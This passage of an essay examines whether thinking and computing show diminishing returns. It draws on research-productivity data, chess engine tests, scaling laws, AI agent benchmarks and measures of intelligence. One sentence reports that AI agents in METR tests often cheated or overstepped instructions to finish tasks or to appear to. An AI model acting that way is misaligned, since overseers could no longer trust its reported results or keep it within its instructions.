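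Yudkowsky's 1996 series of ever-faster machines stops speeding up if each doubling of speed takes twice as much thinking as the last. In the chip figures, each doubling of density between 1971 and 2014 took only about 14% more research than the one before. By this measure, chip research was getting harder far too slowly to cancel out the machines' extra speed. The comparison assumes that thinking speed rises in step with density and that chip research needs nothing except thinking, and neither is quite true. Still, an 18-fold fall in research productivity is much weaker evidence against a speed explosion than it sounds.

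### Are the researchers getting worse?

An 18-fold fall in research productivity could mean that ideas are harder to find, or that science has become worse at finding them. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares science to a car that has slowed down. The road may be rougher or the engine may need repairs, and one has to check the engine before deciding which.

People at the conference that Slate Star Codex describes offered several explanations. One was that the best researchers would be in the field anyway, so expanding it mostly adds less able people. On this view, a field with five geniuses and 500,000 competent researchers makes no more progress than one with five geniuses and five competent researchers. Average productivity falls as the field grows, even though the problems are no harder.

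If this is right, we can infer little about AI from the figures. A company that wants more AI researchers can copy its best one, and the thousandth copy will be just as able as the first. Copies might duplicate each other's work, but that is a different problem from running out of talented researchers.

Others blamed institutions. Researchers spend years in badly paid temporary jobs and much of their time applying for grants, and their funders may not know which projects are promising. AIs might avoid a lot of this. Another possibility is that new researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute, which *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* calls the burden of knowledge. Copying would give AIs an advantage here too.

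Slate Star Codex favors the simplest explanation, that people have already made the easy discoveries. In 1669, the alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in urine. To discover element 117, scientists made a rare isotope of berkelium in Tennessee, shipped it to Russia, attached it to a titanium film and bombarded it with a special isotope of calcium. A worldwide team of theorists then found signs that the element had existed for a few milliseconds.

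The essay also argues that people should have expected this. If ten founders of psychology made ten discoveries worth a page each in an introductory textbook, we should not expect a hundred thousand psychologists to make a hundred thousand such discoveries. If economic growth had kept pace with the 25-fold increase in researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year. The modern West may have a thousand times as many scientists as ancient Greece had, but few people think they make a thousand times as many great discoveries.

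This is a strong argument against the idea that progress should rise in proportion to the number of researchers. It also makes the other explanations look incomplete, because neither a shortage of geniuses nor bad universities would explain such a long pattern across so many fields. But it does not show that returns are exactly logarithmic, since many other curves also flatten. The textbook example has the same problem as Rescher's list of first-rate discoveries, because a textbook's length is limited however many great insights there are. Another example in the essay is that marathon records have not fallen faster even though far more people run. This is closer to the best-of-*n* model for groups, because runners are limited by their bodies and do not use up the easy records as chemists use up the easily found elements.

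*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas are getting harder to find, but that people are also getting better at finding them, through greater efficiency and greater total effort. The growth rate depends on which change is faster. Growth has accelerated over most of history, so people have usually improved faster than ideas have become harder to find, and the slowdown of the last fifty years or so is unusual. This is compatible with the figures from Bloom and colleagues but makes them less discouraging.

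### Are ideas the problem at all?

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth will look like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives the example of a seed company that keeps developing better varieties that farmers don't buy, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or don't want to risk trying them. Yields would stop rising even though the researchers were as productive as ever.

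In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to measure ideas more directly by following the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. On average, the number of patents per unit of research went up. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this link stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth unrelated to their patents declined.

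Asterisk, discussing an earlier version of the work, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by about 50% since 1977. The figure varies so much between firms that the rise is uncertain, but there is no sign of the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues' work would suggest.

Firms might be patenting smaller ideas, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents. These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that later inventors built on them. The patents for the telephone and the typewriter are examples. Firms now produce about three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar of research as they did in 1977.

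This is a serious challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It also runs against Rescher's law, which implies that breakthroughs should become scarcer relative to effort, and more so than ordinary results. But the measure is indirect. Later patents may share an earlier one's vocabulary without drawing much on it, and a patent can influence many others without making anything much better or cheaper. The stock market's valuation of the average patent has fallen, although that could reflect how hard it is to profit from an invention rather than how good it is.

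An article in Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. It cites research by Decker and colleagues, which found that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. The cause is unclear, but established firms may be using their power to keep out competitors, or regulations may make it harder for new firms to enter the market.

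This explanation fits the whole economy better than it fits computer chips. Moore's law measures what engineers can put on a chip, and chipmakers adopted the improvements quickly. Unsold inventions can therefore hardly account for an 18-fold increase in the research needed. For crops, both explanations could be partly right.

Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about what the data show, despite intense debate. Most of the disagreement is about what to count as an idea. American firms now get at least as many patents for their research spending as they did in the 1970s, just as nineteenth-century mathematicians kept producing theorems at a constant or increasing rate. But doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes far more researchers than it used to.

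## How much do machines gain from more computing and more thinking time?

Better chips gave programs far more computing, so records of their performance cover much larger increases in thinking than we can observe in a chess tournament or a growing research field.

### How fast do AI systems work?

The clock of a graphics chip, the kind of processor that runs most AI systems, ticks about a billion times a second, at least ten million times as often as a neuron fires. But Erdil (2024) argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that nothing useful happens in a single tick.

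A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). For each token, a typical large model passes numbers through about 100 layers. Each layer has at least two large matrix multiplications, and each multiplication needs the result of the one before. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a multiplication takes about 100 microseconds if it is to use the chip efficiently, so a token takes

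200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

and the model writes 50 tokens a second. Erdil puts that at perhaps 20 words a second, against one word a second for a person typing quickly. An apparent advantage of ten million has shrunk to about twenty.

The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, so it can do much more thinking in parallel than in a single sequence. But within each sequence, it can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one.

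Language models can run faster than fifty tokens a second. *LLMs can be faster*, on the writer Gwern's website, points out that no law of nature requires a human-level AI to think at human speed, and that chips built for quick responses already give some idea of what faster thinking would look like. Cerebras, which makes such chips, reported about 2,100 tokens a second for a mid-sized open model in October 2024, which is more than 800 words a second by Erdil's conversion.

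A commenter on Erdil's post proposed giving every connection in a model its own circuit, which might run the model a million times faster than a brain. By the commenter's figures, a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 300,000 times as much silicon as one Nvidia H100 chip. Erdil replied that a brain-sized version on a single chip would cover about two square kilometres, and that signals limited by the speed of light could not cross it quickly enough. The commenter would divide it among thousands of chips, but signals would still have a long way to travel.

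Words per second also don't measure how good the words are. A model with fewer layers writes faster but usually worse. Erdil gives the example of chess programs in 1997, which were much faster than people at arithmetic but, on an ordinary home computer, needed far more time than the best players to play as well.

### Searching deeper in chess

Chess programs allow a cleaner test, because the same program can play against itself with more time.

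A simple program looks at every legal move, every reply, every answer to that reply and so on. If there are *b* moves to choose from at each turn, looking *d* turns ahead means examining about bᵈ positions. A program that can examine N positions therefore reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

In chess, *b*, the number of possible moves at each turn, is about 35. *Research Re* (2024), a thesis on game search first published in 1996, gives the example of a program that examines a million positions a second and has two hours for 40 moves. It can examine 180 million positions per move, and log(180,000,000) / log 35 is about 5.3, so it searches five or six turns ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let it search about two turns further. The returns are logarithmic because the number of possible futures multiplies at every turn.

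Good programs avoid much of this by skipping most moves. Alpha-beta search skips any line of play that cannot change the final choice. In the best case, this reduces the effective *b* to its square root, which doubles the search depth for the same amount of computing. Modern programs also skip moves that merely look bad, at some risk of missing a good one.

According to the *Useful data* page of the wiki for Stockfish, a leading free chess program, Stockfish 17 examined about 943,000 positions to reach a nominal depth of 22 turns from the starting position, and 9.1 million to reach 32. Examining about ten times as many positions added ten turns, whereas the simple method would have added about two-thirds of a turn. Stockfish 10, an older version, needs about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49.

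Depth is not the same as strength, though. A computer-chess site tested this by playing Stockfish 9 against copies of itself that searched one turn deeper. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, the extra turn was worth 254 Elo points at a depth of eight, but mostly between 20 and 60 points from a depth of 18 to the mid-20s. The site also gave one copy twice as much time as the other:

| Time for 40 moves | Elo points gained by doubling it |
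|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 109 |
| 30 seconds | 94 |
| 1 minute | 83 |
| 2 minutes | 66 |
| 5 minutes | 46 |
| 10 minutes | 52 |
| 20 minutes | 45 |

The gains shrink by more than half and then seem to level off. But the last two figures come from only 100 games each and could easily be wrong by 40 points, so they are too imprecise to show whether the decline continues.

More draws explain part of the decline. The two copies drew 55% of their games at the fastest setting and 67% at the slowest. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) had found the same pattern in 17,150 games that the program Fritz 6 played against itself. At greater depths, the deeper searcher won less often and drew more often, but it lost about as often. A better player has little to exploit if the opponent makes no serious mistake.

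Programs that learn chess by playing themselves also gain less and less from searching. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small neural network for two and a half days and then tested it with different amounts of search. Its rating was 1,658 when it played its first instinct. With 100 searches a move it reached 2,456, and each further tenfold increase took it to 2,925, then 3,114, then 3,251. The last three steps were therefore worth 469, 189 and 137 points. The network learned nothing between these tests, so everything it gained came from thinking longer. (The two largest searches also explored several lines at once, which may have cost them a few points.)

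A program that plays like a decent club player on first instinct can thus beat any human when it has a few seconds to think. Thinking time has a very large effect here on a mind of fixed quality, and most of that effect comes from the first thousand searches.

The Stockfish tests also compare serial speed with parallel search. In games of about a minute plus 0.6 seconds a move for each side, giving the program eight times as much time added 218 points, while running eight processor threads at once added 179. In faster games, a single thread with eight times as long beat eight threads by 66 points. Extra speed helped somewhat more than extra threads in both cases. The threads share a memory of the positions they have examined, which Kasparov's 5,000 opponents could not.

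Better software can replace a lot of extra thinking time. The chess program Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in fast games, and about 16 times as long in slower ones. Extra time improves play less in slower games, so the older program needs more of it to catch up.

### Five fields and sixty years

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same relationship outside chess. For each of five fields, they collected records of how well systems performed and how much computing power they used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

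| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

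All five lines fit logarithmic returns, meaning that steady improvement needed exponentially more computing power. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. American weather forecasters increased their computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of their three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

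"Explained" is a statistical term here and doesn't imply causation. Two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate closely even if neither causes the other. Thompson and his colleagues reply that before forecasters buy a faster computer, they test the effect directly by running a model for twice as long and checking whether the forecast improves. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson adds that forecasts improved abruptly when a large new machine arrived.

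That is good evidence that computing helps, but the size of the effect is less certain. Thompson also says that users keep redesigning their methods to use the extra power, rather than just running old programs on faster machines, so each line also includes the results of their work. This may be why the chess record looks fairly straight over sixty years, while any single program gains less and less from extra time. On the historical line, a doubling of computing adds about 73 points, roughly the middle of the range that Stockfish 9 showed.

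The oil figures are the weakest. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies, but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its figures looked wrong, leaving one. The 43-point gain is what they found after adjusting for a decline of 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. Gains at this rate also cannot continue for long, since two more tenfold increases in computing would add 86 percentage points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100%.

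A logarithmic line may also describe one way of solving a problem rather than the problem itself. Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the size of the boxes in every direction takes eight times as much computing. In 2023, Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of past weather. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip and beat the leading European model, which needed a supercomputer, on about 90% of the measures DeepMind tested.

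Training GraphCast took weeks and relied on decades of measurements combined with traditional simulations. But once trained, it needed far less computing for each forecast than expected from the old trend line.

The protein-folding data already include the later method, DeepMind's AlphaFold systems, which account for two of the five data points. The task is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of chemical units, and a moderate-sized chain might have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. AlphaFold learned from known structures instead of trying to search all of these. Thompson says the huge increase in computing predicts the systems' success well, but five points are very few for that claim, even though they span a 100,000-fold range. The computing went mostly into training. Once trained, AlphaFold could predict a typical structure in minutes, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions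 for about 200 million proteins.

### Larger training runs

The returns from extra computing depend on how developers use it. They can use it to train a language model (*training compute*), or to let the finished model work for longer, make more attempts or work in a team (*inference compute*).

For training, the best-known curve comes from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2020 measured how a model's loss depends on computing. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. They found

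loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute. Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%, and a million times as much halves it. This is a power law, but such a weak one that over a few tenfold steps it is hard to tell from a logarithm. Developers can also improve on the curve by finding better methods.

Nobody uses a language model for its loss, however, and small improvements in accuracy can make a large difference to long tasks. Sinha and colleagues made this argument in 2025 in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, one mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*. Its chance of finishing is pⁿ, so the longest task it can finish half the time has

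n = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. At 99% accuracy, that is 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is 693. The model's accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point, but it can do tasks ten times as long. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which helps them, but they also tend to make more mistakes after earlier ones.

This may be one reason why the length of tasks that AI can do has grown so quickly. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, measures this length as a model's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The time horizon is usually the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Because task length is measured in human working time, a model with a ten-hour horizon may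 take much less than ten hours to do a ten-hour task.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from February 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Training compute was growing too, but methods were also improving and models were doing more thinking before answering, so we can't tell from the growth in horizons what computing alone would have achieved.

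### Longer thinking

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In OpenAI's chart for its first such model, o1, each doubling of thinking time raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly the same number of percentage points. These gains have to shrink eventually because the test has a maximum score.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues gave models easy questions with distracting details. In one, the model had an apple and an orange, was given an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple, and had to say how many fruits it had. Some models became less accurate the longer they reasoned, because they tried to use the irrelevant number. Others ignored the distractions but applied familiar methods to problems that only looked familiar.

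More recent tests give AI agents hours to write programs, run experiments and revise their work. In most of these tests, agents do better with more time, though the size of the gain varies widely.

On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models rose logarithmically with the time limit, by about five points per doubling. Anthropic's Claude models gained about two points from a doubling at the shortest limits but about ten at the longest, so their gain per doubling was still rising when the test ended. Short runs alone would have made extra time look nearly useless for the Claude models.

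*AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write training tasks for another model. When the time limit went from 45 minutes to three hours, the average score of one agent, Kimi K3, rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The score almost tripled with four times the time, which is much better than the logarithmic curve in the sceptical argument. But the extra time helped mainly by letting the agent test its tasks on the other model and adjust them more often, rather than by letting it reason for longer. A good training task must be neither too easy nor too hard for the other model, and the agent can only find out by having that model try it.

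*PhysDesignBench* (2026) is a harder test, in which agents design physical devices and check them with a simulator. Doubling the time limit to four hours and allowing 60 simulator checks instead of 40 raised one agent's average score from 9.8% to 15.0%. Two of the 16 tasks account for most of the improvement. On another task, the agent used 60 checks instead of five and produced a worse design.

Agents on OWE-Bench's aircraft task sometimes made the same mistake. They kept working after finding their best design, then submitted a worse one. A program that always kept its best result would avoid this, as long as it could tell which result was best.

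An agent's time limit may also change how it works. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested an agent called Malena on machine-learning problems and found that its performance rose steadily with the time limit. After the same number of hours, though, its results varied with the total time allowed. The deadline seems to affect how much the agent explores. Stopping a long run early is therefore a poor way to estimate what a short run would have achieved.

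Extra time helps an agent only if it uses the time well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two agents on research projects lasting days. Both spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. One stopped seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected its paper again. The other tried six approaches, found within fourteen hours that none worked, and never changed its approach after that, though it had 110 hours left. Vinge feared that a mind of fixed capacity would end up repeating itself like a tape loop, and this agent began doing so on its first day.

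### Many attempts

A model can try a problem many times from scratch instead of working on it for longer. Brown and colleagues tested this on real software faults in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). One open model fixed 15.9% of the faults in a single attempt. With 250 attempts at each fault, it produced at least one correct fix for 56% of them. Each tenfold increase in attempts added about 17 percentage points on average.

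This is slower than the formula for independent attempts on a single problem would suggest. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues explained why a whole set of problems behaves differently. The easy problems drop out almost at once, and what remains is a set of very hard ones that each need hundreds or thousands of attempts. If the share of problems with a success rate below *p* is proportional to pᵇ for small *p*, then

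share still unsolved after n attempts ∝ n^(−b)

For example, if *b* is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of problems still unsolved. The returns look weak because of how the problems vary in difficulty, much as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a research field.

In these results, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so a person or program still has to find the correct one. Software faults come with tests that do this automatically. When Brown and colleagues instead chose answers by majority vote, or with another model that scored them, the results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

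On OWE-Bench, one long run matched or beat two runs of half the length on every task. It led by 13 points on training a model and by seven or eight points on designing a building or an aircraft, and it tied on two tasks where the second half of the time mattered least. Repeated attempts should do well on this benchmark because agents can usually tell which of their attempts is better. But in real work later steps depend on earlier ones, and an agent that starts again loses what it has learned.

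### Teams of agents

Agents in a team can divide the work and share what they find. Qian and colleagues (2025) connected up to a thousand agents in networks and found that performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, and then levelling off.

Whether a team helps depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, December 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, keeping the total amount of computing about the same. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide among agents, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. The teams used some of their computing to send messages between agents, which left less for planning.

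The study also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task's problems. Better models may therefore gain less from a team of the same size, at least on tests like these, though they may gain more on work too large for one agent.

These results resemble those from human groups, probably because agents also have to put what they know into messages.

### People and AI against the clock

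In November 2024, METR's RE-Bench gave human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning research problems and the same amounts of time. The experts made 71 eight-hour attempts on seven problems. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours in total and scored twice as high as the best agents with 32.

People seemed to gain much more from extra time, but the comparison was partly between different ways of using it. The agents of 2024 got stuck in long runs, so they did best by making many short attempts and submitting the best one. Each expert worked continuously for eight hours, and the experts' scores for longer periods were also the best of several attempts. The agents could produce and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they could not yet build on one idea for a whole day.

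They have since improved a great deal at this. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* predicted that in under a decade agents would do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, in early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that should take people more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. The estimate of its time horizon ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because the collection had too few long tasks to measure it well.

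By June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one test, they must recreate a complex program without seeing its code. They were significantly weaker on projects that needed strategic judgement. METR also found that agents often cheated or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them, so some of the successes are doubtful.

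These later tests compare an agent's success with the time a person would need, whereas RE-Bench gave both the same deadline. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests comparing agents and people by cost instead, and letting the AI spend between 1% and 100% of what the human work would cost. Still, the agents' early lead no longer disappears after eight hours on software tasks whose results a computer can check. People may still make better use of a long week on open-ended research, judging by the two agents that left most of their budgets unspent.

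## What would twice as intelligent mean, and is there a ceiling?

Extra thinking raises chess programs' Elo ratings and AI agents' percentage scores on tests, but how large these gains look depends partly on the unit. "Logarithmic returns" describes the relationship between two scales, one for the amount of thinking and one for the results. On a different scale for results, the same players in the same games can have power-law returns, or returns that almost stop.

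### The same games on three scales

Suppose a chess program gains 70 Elo points every time its thinking time doubles. That is close to the historical rate for chess programs, though any single program gains less from each further doubling. Elo's formula converts a lead of D points into odds:

odds = 10^(D/400)

The odds are the points the stronger player can expect divided by the points the weaker player can expect. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 70 means about 1.5 to 1, so each doubling of thinking time multiplies the odds by 1.5. With *k* times the thinking time, the lead is 70 × log₂ k, which gives

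odds = k^0.58

Against a copy of itself with the original thinking time, the program would do as follows:

| Thinking time | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 70 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 32 times | 350 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 1,024 times | 700 | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| About a million times | 1,400 | 3,162 to 1 | 99.97% |

The rating grows with the logarithm of thinking time. The odds grow as a power of thinking time, slightly faster than its square root. The expected score levels off because it can't exceed 100%. Going from a thousand times the thinking time to a million times doubles the rating lead, multiplies the odds by 56, and adds less than two percentage points to the expected score.

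Percentage increases in Elo ratings are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A thousand times as much thinking raised a program's rating from 2,800 to 3,500, which a sceptic could call an increase of only 25%. If chess officials added 1,000 points to everybody's rating, the same gain would be 18%, but every prediction would stay the same.

The same problem affects language models. OpenAI's researchers found in 2020 that a model's loss, or prediction error, falls very slowly as training compute grows. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of compute. If we instead defined a model's ability as the 20th power of its accuracy, ability would grow in proportion to compute. Nobody would want to use that measure, but we couldn't reject it based on the loss curve alone.

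The reason has to come from how people will use the results. A professional who plays for prize money cares about the expected score, which can at most double from 50%. Someone for whom every defeat is a disaster cares about the points lost, which a thousand times as much thinking cuts by a factor of almost 29.

Comparing thinking times avoids the problem. The Stockfish tests found that an older version needed six to 16 times as much thinking time to play as well as a newer one, which is true on any scale of playing strength. "Twice as intelligent" could similarly mean that the less intelligent mind needs twice as long to do equally well. But that ratio would vary from task to task, and it would be infinite for a task the less intelligent mind could never do.

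### IQ points and computing power

IQ is even less suited to multiplication than Elo. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score mainly gives a person's rank. Someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98% of people, but that doesn't make them twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 65. An IQ of 200 would mean the best score among about 76 billion people, roughly nine times as many as are alive, and giving a machine an IQ of 1,000 would be meaningless as a rank.

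Newer tests use *item response theory*, which puts each question's difficulty on the same scale as test-takers' ability. A person's chance of answering a question correctly rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, much as a chess player's expected score against a given opponent rises with rating. On a typical question, that chance rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though some questions take only 25 points and others 70 or more.

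A rough estimate from 2026 uses these curves to connect IQ with *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* cites a more exact definition, which is how much larger a system would have to be to match a given performance without any innovation. AI systems typically go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark as effective compute grows about tenfold. If 50 more IQ points and a tenfold increase in effective compute both take a test-taker from usually failing to usually succeeding, then the tenfold increase corresponds to about 50 IQ points. The estimated range is 25 to 100 points.

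On this view, intelligence is the logarithm of effective compute. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases in effective compute, or from nine to 36 across the author's range of estimates. The author thinks the physical limits on computing in the solar system would stop progress at an IQ of around 2,000.

The same figures make superintelligence look far less modest when expressed as odds. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. If that takes ten times the compute, the odds on any one question grow almost as fast as the square of compute. An advantage of 100 IQ points multiplies the odds by more than 6,500. The author therefore warns that differences in IQ matter and ratios don't, and that an AI 100 points ahead of its opponents could reliably beat them if it chose where to compete.

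One of the objections readers raised to the estimate was that people design and publish benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for current systems, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that the S-curves are symmetrical and about equally wide only when compute is on a logarithmic scale, which makes that scale the simplest description. This is a reasonable argument for the choice of scale, but it gives little support to the figure of 50.

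Another reader pointed out that companies sell small versions of their models that are far cheaper to run than the large ones but don't seem 30 to 100 IQ points worse. The author answered that the small models learn from the large ones, and that this unusually efficient training distorts the calculation.

The estimate also combines results from two different kinds of test. The 50 IQ points come from single questions, while the tenfold increase comes from whole benchmarks, which mix easy and hard questions and so take longer to master than any one of them. That would make 50 points too low. But one project that gives AI models unpublished IQ questions found that the best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as the author assumes, this is only 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase, below the stated range. The author expects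 such tests to understate progress, since some questions are much easier for AI than for people and others much harder. The best check would be to track the performance of many AI models on individual IQ questions, which apparently nobody has done.

The author acknowledges that two people whose IQs differ by 50 points do not have brains that differ tenfold in computing power. The difference in IQ must come mostly from the human equivalent of better software or better training.

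### The length of a task

Unlike IQ, task length has a natural zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. One estimate from early 2026 was that the time horizons METR measures were growing about tenfold a year. If effective compute was also growing tenfold a year, time horizons rose in proportion to it, which is a linear return. The same year of progress would then add 50 points on the IQ scale and multiply time horizons by ten.

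A machine that can do tasks ten times as long is not ten times as intelligent in any obvious sense. A long task may be a series of easy ones, and the machine may only have become more careful. The improvement still matters to anyone who wants to hand over a month of work.

### What another point is worth

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also writes that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

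To see how the two fit together, let each tenfold increase in resources R add one unit of intelligence, and let each unit multiply the value V by *m*. Then

V ∝ R^(log₁₀ m)

If *m* is 2, value grows as the 0.3 power of resources, so each extra dollar invested brings less value. If *m* is 10, value grows in proportion to resources, and if *m* is 100, it grows with their square. "Super-exponential" means that *m* itself rises with each unit, so value would eventually outgrow any fixed power of resources. In that case, the fact that intelligence grows only logarithmically with resources would not be a reason to stop investing.

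The essay gives no measurements of *m*, and Altman's company depends on the investment in question. On any one task, value usually follows an S-curve as intelligence increases. A mind that cannot design a working drug earns nothing, a slightly better one may earn a fortune, and a much better one earns little more from the same drug. Altman's curve holds only if new and more valuable tasks keep coming within reach as the value of the old ones levels off. That may well happen, but nobody can tell from a scaling curve whether it will.

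### The best possible player

If intelligence has a maximum, no choice of units will let a mind exceed it. The measure that Hutter uses has one. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives every agent π a score between zero and one:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is how well the agent can expect to do in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more, and one whose description is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent with infinite computing power, has the highest possible score.

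Hutter illustrates the ceiling with games. In a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, a player who never loses and takes every chance to win is as intelligent as anyone can be. Making that player a million times faster would only end the game sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. No computer could do that in practice, so chess players can keep improving without ever reaching the limit.

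A ceiling doesn't settle whether intelligence could "explode", because the answer depends on how we measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence I rises steadily from zero to the maximum of one at time 1, without exploding. But if we measure its intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, it scores 2 when I is 0.5, 10 when I is 0.9 and 1,000 when I is 0.999. This score goes to infinity in finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

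Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. An increase of 0.001 seems like a tiny improvement anywhere on the scale, and a perfect player seems a thousand times as intelligent as one with a score of 0.001, not infinitely more so.

For some purposes, though, people care about the stretched scale, as with long tasks that a single mistake ruins. If a model's chance *p* of getting each step right is close to one, the number of steps it has an even chance of finishing is almost exactly 0.69/(1 − p), which is Hutter's stretched scale times a constant. A tiny improvement on the original scale can therefore let the model do much longer tasks.

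Hutter suggests that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, just as a fraction of a second decides a race. But games between near-perfect chess programs increasingly end in draws. Whether small advantages matter near the ceiling seems to depend on whether the game allows a draw.

Nobody knows how far below the ceiling people are. Hutter suspects they are far below it, but cannot rule out that they already achieve their goals almost as well as possible. If they do, faster or better-informed minds could still outdo them, but better thinking would add little.

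### A rounder ball

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the distance to the ceiling may be small. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a more intelligent system needs less experience to become good at something new. In a 2026 post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet concluded that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, where further improvements are marginal once the ball is nearly round.

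Suppose the best possible learner needs 50 examples to master a skill. A machine could then be at most twice as efficient as a person who needs 100 examples, but in theory a thousand times as efficient as a person who needs 50,000. The bound certainly exists, because no learner can get more information out of data than the data contain. Chollet accepts that individuals have not reached it, but doesn't measure how close they are.

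Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but calls the rest of the claim mostly wrong.

The comparison with a ball is also less reassuring than it sounds. There is a limit to how smooth a mirror can be, and an ordinary bathroom mirror is already very smooth. But the German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall, and no number of bathroom mirrors could do the same job.

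Chollet's claim puts no limit on speed. He lists faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall as advantages that machines will have besides intelligence, and argues that people can mostly get these from external tools. This is partly true of memory, since people can write things down, but much less true of speed, since a person simulating von Neumann on paper would be extremely slow. A computer is a better tool than paper, but we learn less about the person as the computer does more of the thinking.

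### How much of the future can anyone predict?

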